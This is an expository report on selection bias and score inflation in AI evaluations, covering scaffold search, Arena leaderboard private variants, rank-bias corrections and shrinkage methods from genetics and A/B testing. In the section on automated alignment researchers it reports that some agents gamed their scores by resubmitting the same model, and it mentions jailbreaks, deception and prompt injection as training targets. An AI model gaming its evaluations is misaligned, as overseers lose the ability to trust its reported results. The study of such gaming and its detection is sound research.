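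With Claude, the score rose in 19 games and fell in four. The average difference was 34.2 points, with a standard error of about 7, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading small symbols. It finished one of six levels in 1,415 actions when it could only write notes. When it could write tools, it wrote one that read the exact pixels, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions.

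The 80% increase depends partly on the scoring rule. A level's score is the square of the ratio of human actions to agent actions, capped slightly above human performance, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a human gets a quarter of the points. The number of levels completed per game rose by less, from 4.5 to 6.2 with Claude (about 38%) and from 3.5 to 4.8 with GPT-5.6 Terra (about 37%).

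In the second set of games, from EdgeBench, agents write and improve programs that play games such as NetHack. Both methods had 12 hours, including any time spent editing the scaffold. Harness scaling raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, an average improvement of 11%. This is weaker evidence because there were only five games. One theme-park game supplied 72% of the net gain with GPT-5.4. The reported score is also the highest each run reached at any time, so it is a selection score for both methods.

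These results support adapting a scaffold to one game, but they don't show that the adapted scaffold would help in another. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that scaffolds can transfer. Models revised a minimal scaffold using 160 tasks and were then tested on 448 new ones. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the score on the new tasks from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 achieved with a human-built scaffold.

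About four fifths of that gain came from search tasks, where the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5. On office tasks it rose by only 3.2 points. The benchmark also favours scaffold changes by design, because the researchers first evolved 12 scaffolds on other tasks, then kept the tasks on which better scaffolds tended to score higher. The gain is real for tasks of that kind, but it would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks.

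A scaffold can also help mainly with tasks that the model already solves some of the time. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Elicitation or Expansion* by giving each scaffold up to 64 or 128 attempts per test task. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges, an optimized scaffold raised a 20-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy by 25 points, putting it 16 points ahead of a 120-billion-parameter model with the original scaffold. The larger model caught up at 11 attempts, and after 64 it had solved 60% of the tasks at least once, compared with 56% for the smaller model.

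Within 64 attempts, the optimized scaffold solved seven tasks that the original had not, but failed four that the original had solved. This difference is too small to show wider coverage. The first-attempt gain is still valuable to anyone who can't check 64 answers. On HotpotQA, however, the optimized scaffold made some new answers possible. For one question, the original scaffold repeated the question as its second search query and never found the article it needed in 128 attempts. The optimized scaffold searched for the name it had just found and reached the article 125 times.

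### A majority vote as the baseline

Like RandOpt, a searched scaffold that calls the model several times per question needs a baseline that also makes several calls. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared searched scaffolds with a majority vote over five or ten answers. It also compared two published search methods, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, with a simple search that asked a language model for 50 independent scaffolds and kept the best.

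All three searches selected scaffolds using problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, with three attempts at each problem. On the 2025 problems, the scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 points, while the accuracy of majority voting fell by only about 5. The scaffolds from all three searches ended up less accurate than majority voting.

Luck can explain the extra fall. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to 0.5 points would take about 60 repetitions of the 2025 problems. With three repetitions, it is therefore about 2.2 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would appear about 5 points better than it is. The majority votes also fell by 5 points, so the total drop would be about 10.

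When the researchers scored the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, accuracy on the 2024 problems also fell, and ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had only a 49% chance of beating the one from the simple search. They then rescored the simple search's top candidates with more repetitions before choosing one, and found a scaffold about as good as a ten-answer majority vote. If only the top 20% of candidates are rescored, this takes roughly half as much evaluation as testing every candidate that thoroughly.

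### What a fair match has to equalize

The number of attempts is a poor measure of compute when attempts differ in length. A scaffold that prompts the model to check its work may use far more tokens per attempt. In the ARC-AGI-3 comparison, the budget of 2,000 actions per game didn't include the 132 calls per game that Claude Opus 4.8 made to its own tools, so runs with the same action budget could use different numbers of tokens.

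The compute used to edit the scaffold also matters. Wang and colleagues didn't count it on Terminal-Bench because an edit takes little compute compared with an attempt, and because counting it would only make harness evolution look worse. This is reasonable for harness evolution, because one edit serves all 89 tasks. But the omission could matter more for harness scaling, which makes up to four edits for every five attempts.

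Two methods may get different feedback from the same number of scorer calls. A pass/fail result provides less information than a report of which test failed and why. If one method can use the grader to choose its final answers, the other should be able to as well.

Expert knowledge in the prompt can also help a search method. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem, and it matched its published result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. If only one method in a comparison gets such hints, readers may attribute to its search a gain that came from the hints.

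Finally, a fair comparison spreads the cost of a search over its later use. If a search costs S attempts and each later task costs c attempts, the average cost over Q tasks is

S/Q + c.

Harness evolution on Terminal-Bench used 5 × 89 = 445 attempts for its search. The evolved harness then needs one attempt per new task, while parallel sampling needs no search but makes five attempts per task. Harness evolution therefore uses fewer total attempts after about 111 new tasks. A comparison on the original 89 tasks can't show this saving, which matters only if the evolved harness also helps on new tasks.

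Some newer studies are designed to separate search from evaluation. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) gives every search a fixed number of test runs and scores only its final scaffold on tasks the search can't access. *HarnessCompass* (2026) develops scaffolds on 50 software tasks and reports results separately on 450 others. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) scores its scaffolds only after the search has finished, so a lucky score can't influence which version the search keeps.

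### AI agents that search for alignment methods

AI agents can search for training methods in the same way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistakes) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

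Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. They could see each other's results. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total. In the comparison with human researchers, the search scored roughly 150 methods for each failure.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

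(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

It then took the geometric mean, so a method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%. A method scores zero if there is even one benchmark it doesn't improve. Methods also had to pass checks on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

The agents never saw the test questions, but they saw the scores and used them to decide what to try next. The best score is therefore a selection score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150 noisy results, but they don't estimate the size of the bias.

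As a rough calculation, suppose three benchmarks have 200 questions each, roughly the average size, and training raises accuracy on each from 50% to 90%. This closes 80% of the gap, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. If 150 methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the top scorer would appear about 6 points better than it is. Random variation between training runs would increase this inflation, while shared errors and real differences between methods would reduce it.

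On deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs. Averaging doesn't remove the inflation, because each run contributes its highest score.

Some agents tried to exploit the noise. The study's monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a higher score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One resubmission, of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result. Scoring the leading methods again on fresh questions would remove the incentive to resubmit.

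### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this.

The agents and the human researchers had the same target models, benchmarks and main rules, but very different amounts of feedback. The agents could revise their methods after every score. The researchers submitted a written proposal, which the study's team implemented and trained with three random seeds, so the researchers couldn't fix a mistake or adjust a setting after seeing a result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues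 say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison for these reasons.

The comparison also uses the benchmarks that the agents' search optimized for. The paper doesn't report how the human ideas did on the hidden evaluations, so it can't show whether the agents would keep their lead there.

For deception, Anthropic contrasts the agents' 85% with 20% for six human researchers. The first figure averages the best result from each of several searches, while the second averages all six human proposals. The gap between the best methods on each side is much smaller. Anthropic puts it at 20%, which is a lead of about 14 points if relative and 20 points if absolute. Both exceed the 6 points of inflation calculated above, so the agents' best method was probably better. But the lead may come from the 150 scored attempts rather than better ideas.

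In a second, more closely matched experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from human ideas and let the agents choose the direction in 30 others. The two groups performed similarly. All the searches used the same kind of agent and feedback, and all could move away from the original idea, so a good starting idea may matter less once an agent can make many scored attempts.

The agents cost less than a human researcher if only their use of the language model is counted. At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, while one person working eight hours at $150 an hour costs $1,200. In Anthropic's earlier study of automated researchers, the cost was $22 an hour with training included. The agents' 150 training runs, at half an hour each, also take 75 GPU-hours, compared with about 1.5 for a human idea with three seeds.

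### Results on hidden evaluations

The study also tested each failure on a benchmark the agents never saw. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard scored higher than the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. These scores did not affect the ranking, so they are good evidence of real improvement. However, some hidden benchmarks were drawn from the same source as one the agents had optimized, such as different games from the same collection, so the improvement may not extend to very different situations.

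Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which made it a validation set for later tests. One of those tests used Petri, in which an AI auditor invents conversations that might provoke the bad behaviour and a judge rates the responses from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods improved on the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

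For two failures, Chen and colleagues also ran the audit on methods from lower down the leaderboard:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Reported method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

*Average ratings; lower is safer. In prompt injection, the model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading.*

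The audit showed little or no further improvement from the middle of the leaderboard to the top. Inflation near the top would produce this pattern, as it did when Cendra and colleagues retested modified models. Chen and colleagues suggest other explanations, including a limit on how safe such small models can become in 30 minutes of training. Four methods per failure are too few to decide between these explanations.

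The agents' methods generalized much less when the search used only one benchmark. In one such run on prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark used in the search, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. Selection noise doesn't fully explain this difference. The method was also fitted to something specific to that benchmark, which testing on new questions from the same benchmark would not have revealed.

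The gains may also have come with a loss of capability that the checks were too weak to detect. The checks rejected a method only if its confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's, which in practice allowed drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The score for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Any one drop could be chance, but if training had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would drop only about once in 1,000 times.

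In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The search optimized the Petri score, which had been a held-out test for the small models, so the 65% is a selection score. Confirming the gain would require a separate audit.

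## Leaderboards and the choice among private model variants

A developer who tests several versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishes only the best has run best-of-N over whole models. The published score is then a selection score, and readers can't tell how many versions the developer tested because they see only the best one.

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies most reward models. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their matchups.

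### Counting the private variants

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and used the anonymous models' answers about their identity to work out who had made them. They found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta tested its 27 in March, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for vision models. These counts are probably low, because the sample could have missed variants that rarely appeared.

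Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to LMArena about how rarely its models appeared. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operators dispute that large companies got special treatment. They say any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs, which may not have known they could submit them.

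The two sides also disagree about whether the policy was public. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, announced in March 2024 that developers could test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. But in its reply, LMArena promised to "explicitly state" in future that developers may test multiple variants, so the earlier policy apparently hadn't made this clear.

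### How much of the gain is luck

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose variants score 1200 on average. Publishing the best of 20 raised the expected score by about 50 points. An earlier version of the simulation gave about 100 points for 10 variants, and the paper's summary of findings still contains that figure.

The operators objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the original simulation mixed two effects. Testing helps the developer find the better variant when variants truly differ, but their scores can also differ only because each has a limited number of votes. When the operators simulated identical variants using real Arena data, the best of 50 gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

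A rough calculation supports the operators' figure. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a win rate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6.3 points on Arena's scale. The best of 50 equally good variants should score about 14 points too high, or slightly less if some votes are ties. With 27 variants, the inflation is about 13 points at 3,000 votes each and 22 points at 1,000.

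The normal model can also split the 50-point gain in the other simulation into inflation and real gain. A gain of that size from 20 variants implies that their scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had between 1,000 and 3,000 votes, about 3 to 8 of the 50 points would be inflation. The rest would come from real differences between the variants, whose size was an assumption of the simulation.

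However, a real difference in Arena score may not reflect a difference in general quality. If voters prefer one variant's style, this scorer bias will keep it ahead no matter how many people vote.

Private testing also gives developers more of the site's prompts, which they can use for training. In Cohere's experiment, going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts it collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. When Singh and colleagues trained models on Arena data, the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

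### Submitting the same model twice

To test the effect on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two variants of a larger model that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

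The operators correctly answered that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was within normal noise. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the higher of the two scores benefits from that noise. The reported intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points per copy, so publishing the higher score would inflate the result by about 6 points on average.

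The 38-point gap between the two different variants is about 2.2 standard errors, which is weak evidence that one was better. The paper describes their scores as the "extreme ends" of the variants' scores, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

### Arena's rules now

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score, including those of private variants, and cap the number each developer can test at once, for example at three. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does neither. Developers may test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints" and receive the results privately. Only models that are publicly available, or will be within two weeks, appear on the leaderboard. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company earns money by selling evaluations to customers that include model developers.

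The main change is a "preliminary" label, which Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates to September 2025. When a developer releases a model it has tested anonymously, the score carries this label until the model has enough fresh votes. The operators had earlier proposed labeling only models from groups of more than 10 variants and removing the label after 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers every model first tested anonymously but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough.

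Fresh votes are a form of held-out rescoring, but they remove the inflation quickly only if the site drops the old votes. Suppose a model's score was inflated by 11 points after 3,000 private votes. If those votes still count, the inflation falls to about 6.6 points after 2,000 fresh votes and reaches 1.1 only after 27,000. A score based on fresh votes alone would not have this inflation. Arena can calculate scores this way, as it did in July 2026 when it limited one model's scores on four leaderboards to votes cast since the start of that month.

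The same issue could affect measures of alignment. In October 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks agents on failures such as unauthorized actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. A developer who tested many variants and published the one with the best score would overstate that variant's reliability.

### Inflation at every rank

Ranking inflates the top score even if every developer submits just one model, because ranking itself selects the highest score. Scores at other ranks can be biased too. Suppose five models would each solve 75% of tasks in the long run, and each is tested on 500 tasks with independent errors. On average, the first-place score is 2.3 points too high and the second-place score is 1.0 point too high. The middle score is about right, and the fourth- and fifth-place scores are too low by 1.0 and 2.3 points.

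Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, define the bias at rank k as the average difference between the score listed at that rank and the true score of whichever model is there. For a group of equally good models, they prove that this bias is approximately

δ / √N,

where N is the number of tasks and δ depends on the rank within the group and on how strongly the models' results on the same task are correlated.

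### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate the effect of chance from a single dataset. It treats the benchmark's tasks as the whole population of tasks and builds simulated benchmarks by drawing from them at random, with replacement. In the ordinary version, each simulated benchmark has as many tasks as the real one.

The bootstrap underestimates inflation when models are nearly tied. If two models are equally good, one will usually still lead on the real benchmark by luck. The bootstrap treats that lead as a real difference in ability, so that model wins too often in the simulated benchmarks. A larger benchmark doesn't fix this, because the lucky lead and the noise in the simulated benchmarks shrink at the same rate.

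Xu and colleagues use the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which draws fewer tasks so that the noise is large compared with the lucky lead:

1. Draw m tasks with replacement, keeping all the models' results on each task together. By default, m is N^0.9, or 268 tasks for a benchmark of 500.
2. Rank the models on those tasks.
3. At each rank, subtract the model's score on the full benchmark from its score in the draw.
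4. Average these differences over thousands of draws.
5. Multiply by √(m/N), because smaller samples are noisier and exaggerate the inflation.

For two equally good models with normally distributed errors, this procedure recovers on average a share 1/√(1 + m/N) of the true inflation. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true accuracies of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks, and their results closely match this formula:

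| Tasks drawn | Share recovered, formula | Share recovered, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (ordinary bootstrap) | 71% | – |
| 268 | 81% | 82% |
| 41 | 96% | 96% |

Drawing very few tasks makes the correction too large when models really do differ. With true accuracies of 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always wins, and the winner's score is inflated by only 0.008 points. But the correction subtracts about 0.18 points when it draws 268 tasks and 0.82 points when it draws 41. The default is a compromise, and in simulations with many models it did well unless all of them were tied.

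This method doesn't need a model of how true scores are distributed, as shrinkage does, or a new derivation for each way of choosing a winner, as conditional inference does.

### Adjustments on 14 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues' method, RULER, combines the score adjustments with measures of how certain each rank is. It gives each model a rank interval that covers at least 80% of the model's positions in the simulated benchmarks. Going down the leaderboard, RULER puts models in the same tier as long as their intervals all share at least one rank.

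Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix problems in real software. In their snapshot, based on the February 2026 leaderboard, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. RULER lowers both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the simulated benchmarks, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. Both leaders' rank intervals run from first to sixth place.

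These are the results for seven of the 14 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score (%) | Adjustment (points) | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.50 | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |
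| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6 | 0.12 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 0.54 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |

The adjustments range from 0.09 to 3.86 points across all 14 benchmarks and exceed one point on seven of them. As with pools of prompts, the number of entries poorly predicts the inflation. If all 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified were equally good and had independent errors, the top score would be about 5 points too high. The estimated inflation is much lower because few entries score close to the top and entries tend to fail on the same tasks.

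A language model judges the answers on AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench. The small adjustments on these benchmarks account only for chance in which tasks were included. RULER treats the judge's recorded verdicts as fixed, so it doesn't account for variation between judge calls or a judge's consistent preference for certain answers.

In 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points, the estimated inflation for the leaders in the 2026 snapshot. Xu and colleagues conclude that a developer claiming a new record should lead by more than the estimated inflation. That is a sensible warning, but it doesn't show that those seven records were due to luck. The previous record was also a selected score, so subtracting it from the new one cancels some of the inflation. The inflation may also have been different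 when each record was set.

### Checking the correction on held-out tasks

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half. They ranked the models and calculated the correction on one half, then scored the same models on the other. Over 200 splits of each benchmark, the top score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. For ranks two to five, the correction cut the error by about half. These errors are larger than they would be on the full leaderboards, because halving the number of tasks should multiply the inflation by about 1.4.

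The check measures average bias, so errors in opposite directions on different splits of a benchmark cancel. The correction helps less with any single leaderboard. In simulations designed to resemble SWE-bench Verified, it cut the winner's average inflation from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical error (root mean square) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55.

The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, so a model that handles one project well may gain on many tasks at once. Xu and colleagues tried resampling within projects and resampling whole projects, and the adjustment hardly changed (1.20 and 1.16 points, versus 1.12 for ordinary resampling in the same test). Other benchmarks, including the telecom part of Tau2, could be more sensitive. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty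 in LLM Benchmarks*, found that model rankings on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, vary substantially between subjects. A benchmark with a different mix of subjects could therefore have a different winner, even with the same number of questions.

### Why the correction misses unpublished variants

RULER also assumes a fixed set of models and can rerank only those whose results it has. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants on a benchmark and publishes the best. If the error specific to each variant has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the published score is about 2.4 points too high. This inflation comes from selecting the highest of 27 scores, but RULER has no results for the other 26 variants. If the next model on the leaderboard is far behind, the published variant wins in nearly every simulated benchmark and RULER makes almost no adjustment.

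On a benchmark with public tasks, developers can test private variants on their own computers, so even the leaderboard's operator may not know about these tests. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many variants a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being statistically significant, rather than estimating how many were tested.

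The required lead depends on how correlated the variants' scores are. In the examples studied, 27 related variants require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones.

They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks. The leader of its first version was 2.61 standard errors ahead of the model used for comparison. With no assumption about correlation between variants, that lead stays significant for up to 11 variants. Correlations like those in known model families raise the limit to between 13 and 17. With 27 variants, the lead stays significant only if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. Outsiders cannot check these correlations for models that the developer never published.

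Measuring the correlation incorrectly can also make a lead look safer than it is. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and found a correlation of 0.90 across all questions from two benchmarks, but only 0.46 between the variants' average scores. The leaderboard weights benchmarks equally, although GSM8K has 1,319 questions and MMLU has 14,042. GSM8K therefore contributed 91% of the noise in the average, and the variants agreed much less on it than on MMLU. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92, so the result depends heavily on what counts as an independent task.

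Accounting for hidden variants wouldn't change the conclusion for most neighbouring models on this leaderboard. Of 394 leads over the next model from another developer, 391 weren't statistically significant even before any correction for selection, partly because the leaderboard is so crowded that neighbouring scores are nearly equal.

Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers to report how many candidates they tested and to provide a record showing that they fixed the set before seeing any benchmark results. The record matters because Yang and Chen's calculation doesn't cover variants that a developer creates in response to earlier scores.

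### How often the listed winner is the best

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, estimates how often the top-ranked model is truly the best of those listed. In data modelled on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with prompts redrawn each time, the top-ranked model was the best between 0% and 58% of the time.

The paper's remedy is to report a set of plausible winners, using Multiple Comparisons with the Best. This method compares models on the same prompts and removes a model from the set only if another beats it by more than chance could reasonably explain. It sets the threshold for all the comparisons together, so that the set contains the truly best model at least 95% of the time. On the simulated leaderboards, the sets contained 8 to 35 models.

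The listed winner can still be a good choice. If 20 models are within half a point of each other, a user who picks the winner loses at most half a point. The set is more useful for judging a developer's claim to have the best model, and for deciding whether to choose by price or safety instead.

Some leaderboards do have a clear winner. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, calculated a similar set for Chatbot Arena's Bradley–Terry scores, and it contained only one model.

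## Corrections from genetics, online experiments and statistics

In a genome-wide association study, geneticists compare the DNA of people with and without a disease at up to millions of positions to find variants that are more common in one group. To limit false alarms, they usually report a variant only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸. The estimated effects of the variants that pass tend to shrink when researchers repeat the study with new participants. The cause is the same as in best-of-N, except that variants are selected for passing a fixed threshold rather than for scoring higher than the other candidates.

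Companies have a similar problem with A/B tests. They launch the features that tested well, and the measured gains add up to more than the features' actual combined effect.

### Correcting for a threshold

Let z be a variant's estimated effect divided by its standard error, and let μ be the true effect on the same scale. A variant passes the usual threshold if z is above 5.45 or below −5.45. A variant with μ = 3 passes only 0.7% of the time, but when it does, its z averages about 5.8, nearly twice the true effect. A variant with μ = 7 passes 94% of the time, and its z then averages 7.1. This fits the observation in *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* that the bias is worst when a study has little power and uses a strict threshold.

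Zöllner and Pritchard (2007) based their estimate on the likelihood of the data given that the variant was significant, as *Genome-wide association reveals three SNPs associated with sporadic amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* explains. Zhong and Prentice (2008) applied the same idea to estimates with roughly normal errors. Among results that pass a threshold c, the density of z is proportional to

φ(z − μ) / [Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)],

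where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below a given point. The denominator is the chance of passing. The corrected estimate is the μ that makes this expression largest for the observed z:

| Observed z | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | 0.5 |
| 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 8.0 | 8.0 |

The correction barely changes a result far above the threshold but almost erases one just above it. It is also unstable near the threshold, where a difference of 0.4 in z changes the estimate by about 4. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* points out that this method ignores the other variants in the study, even though they could show how large true effects usually are.

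### Adding up the gains of launched features

Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, corrected the total for a set of launched features. Suppose feature i has a true gain aᵢ and a measured gain xᵢ with standard error σᵢ, and the company launches it if xᵢ is more than b standard errors above zero. On average, the feature adds an error of

σᵢ × φ(b − aᵢ/σᵢ)

to the total. The sum runs over every feature the company tested, because any of them could have been launched by luck.

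Suppose a company tests 100 features that each raise sales by 0.5%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, and launches those with a measured gain above 1.96 points. It launches about seven. Their measured gains add up to 17.3 points on average, but the real total is 3.6. The company could discover the gap by withholding all the launched features from a random group of users and comparing sales.

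The true gains in the formula are unknown, so Lee and Shen substitute the measured ones. In this example, the estimated correction averages 16.6 points rather than the required 13.7. The resulting total of 0.8 points is too low, but much closer to the truth than 17.3. The calculation also needs the results of the failed experiments, so an outsider who sees only the launched features can't do it.

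*MUSE* (2025) distinguishes this correction to a total from corrections to individual estimates. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) notes that the bias persists even with infinitely many experiments if each has a limited sample. With 1,000 such features, for example, both the real total and the error would be ten times as large.

### Shrinkage, step by step

Shrinkage uses the spread of all the scores to judge how much of the winner's lead is real. In the example from the start of this report, the best of 16 candidates led the average by 7.9 points. The calculation has five steps:

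1. Calculate the variance of the candidates' scores, which is 20.
2. Calculate the noise variance from the number of test questions or from repeated scores. Here it is 16.
3. Subtract to get the variance of the true values, 20 − 16 = 4.
4. Divide by the total variance to get the reliability, 4/20 = 0.2.
5. Multiply the winner's lead by the reliability, which gives 7.9 × 0.2 = 1.6 points.

Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, because the data supply the spread of true values that a Bayesian would otherwise have to assume. The result is sensitive to step 2. If a developer underestimates the noise variance as 8, the variance of the true values appears to be 12, the reliability 0.6 and the real lead 4.7 points, about three times the correct figure. This could happen if the model answers every question twice, giving the same answer each time, and the developer counts the repeats as new questions.

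If some candidates have noisier scores than others, shrinkage can also change the winner. Suppose candidate A leads the average by 8 points with a noise variance of 16, and candidate B leads by 6 points with a noise variance of 4. A's estimated real lead is 8 × 4/20 = 1.6 points and B's is 6 × 4/8 = 3 points, so B is the better choice.

The same method works for the total gain from launched features. *Overcoming the winner's curse* shows that if the company's assumptions about the distribution of true gains are right, the sum of the shrunken estimates for the features it launches is an unbiased estimate of their total gain. This is because the launch decision depends only on the measured gain, which the shrunken estimate already takes into account. A post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse"*, recommends a multilevel model, which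 estimates the individual gains and their distribution together.

### Tweedie's formula

The five steps assume that true values are normally distributed. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines a more general rule, which Robbins first reported in 1956. If p(y) is the density of scores across all candidates and e² is the noise variance, the best estimate of a candidate's true value is

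y + e² × (slope of log p at y).

The noise still has to be normal, but the true values can have any distribution. This is because p(y) is a sum of bell curves, one centred on each possible true value θ, and the slope of each curve at y is −(y − θ)/e² times its height. Averaging over the possible values of θ shows that the slope of log p at y is −(y − average θ)/e², where the average is over candidates that score y. Solving for that average gives the formula.

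For normal scores with a variance of 20, the slope of log p at a lead of 7.9 is −7.9/20. The estimate is 7.9 − 16 × 7.9/20 = 1.6, the same as before.

Geneticists estimate p from the scores themselves. They divide the range of z into intervals of equal width, count the variants in each, fit a smooth curve to the counts and use the slope of the curve's logarithm. *SumVg* uses the formula to estimate how much all the variants in a study together contribute to a disease's heritability.

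### Heavy tails, few candidates and shared errors

The general formula can give very different results from simple shrinkage when a few candidates are exceptional. Suppose the true values have a variance of 1 for 90% of candidates and 31 for the other 10%. The overall variance is still 4, so simple shrinkage would multiply every lead by 0.2. Under the general formula, a lead of 7.9 points is most likely luck and should shrink to 1.3 points. A lead of 15 points most likely belongs to an exceptional candidate and should shrink only to 8.3, whereas simple shrinkage would reduce it to 3.

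Exceptionally bad candidates cause the opposite error. They raise the variance of the true values, which makes the scores seem more reliable, but they provide little information about the differences among the best candidates. This happened with Hu and Tang's prompts when a few rewrites scored very badly.

Estimating a whole curve takes many candidates, and the slope is hardest to estimate at the top, where there are few scores. Efron writes that empirical Bayes needs large numbers of parallel problems. A genetic study has millions of variants, but a prompt search may have only 16 candidates. With so few, even the variance is hard to estimate. In the worked example, the variance of the observed scores would fall below the noise variance of 16 about half the time with four candidates, a third of the time with 16 candidates, and 7% of the time with 100. Step 3 would then give zero or less,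 and the developer would conclude that the candidates don't differ. Pooling the variances from earlier searches on similar tasks would help.

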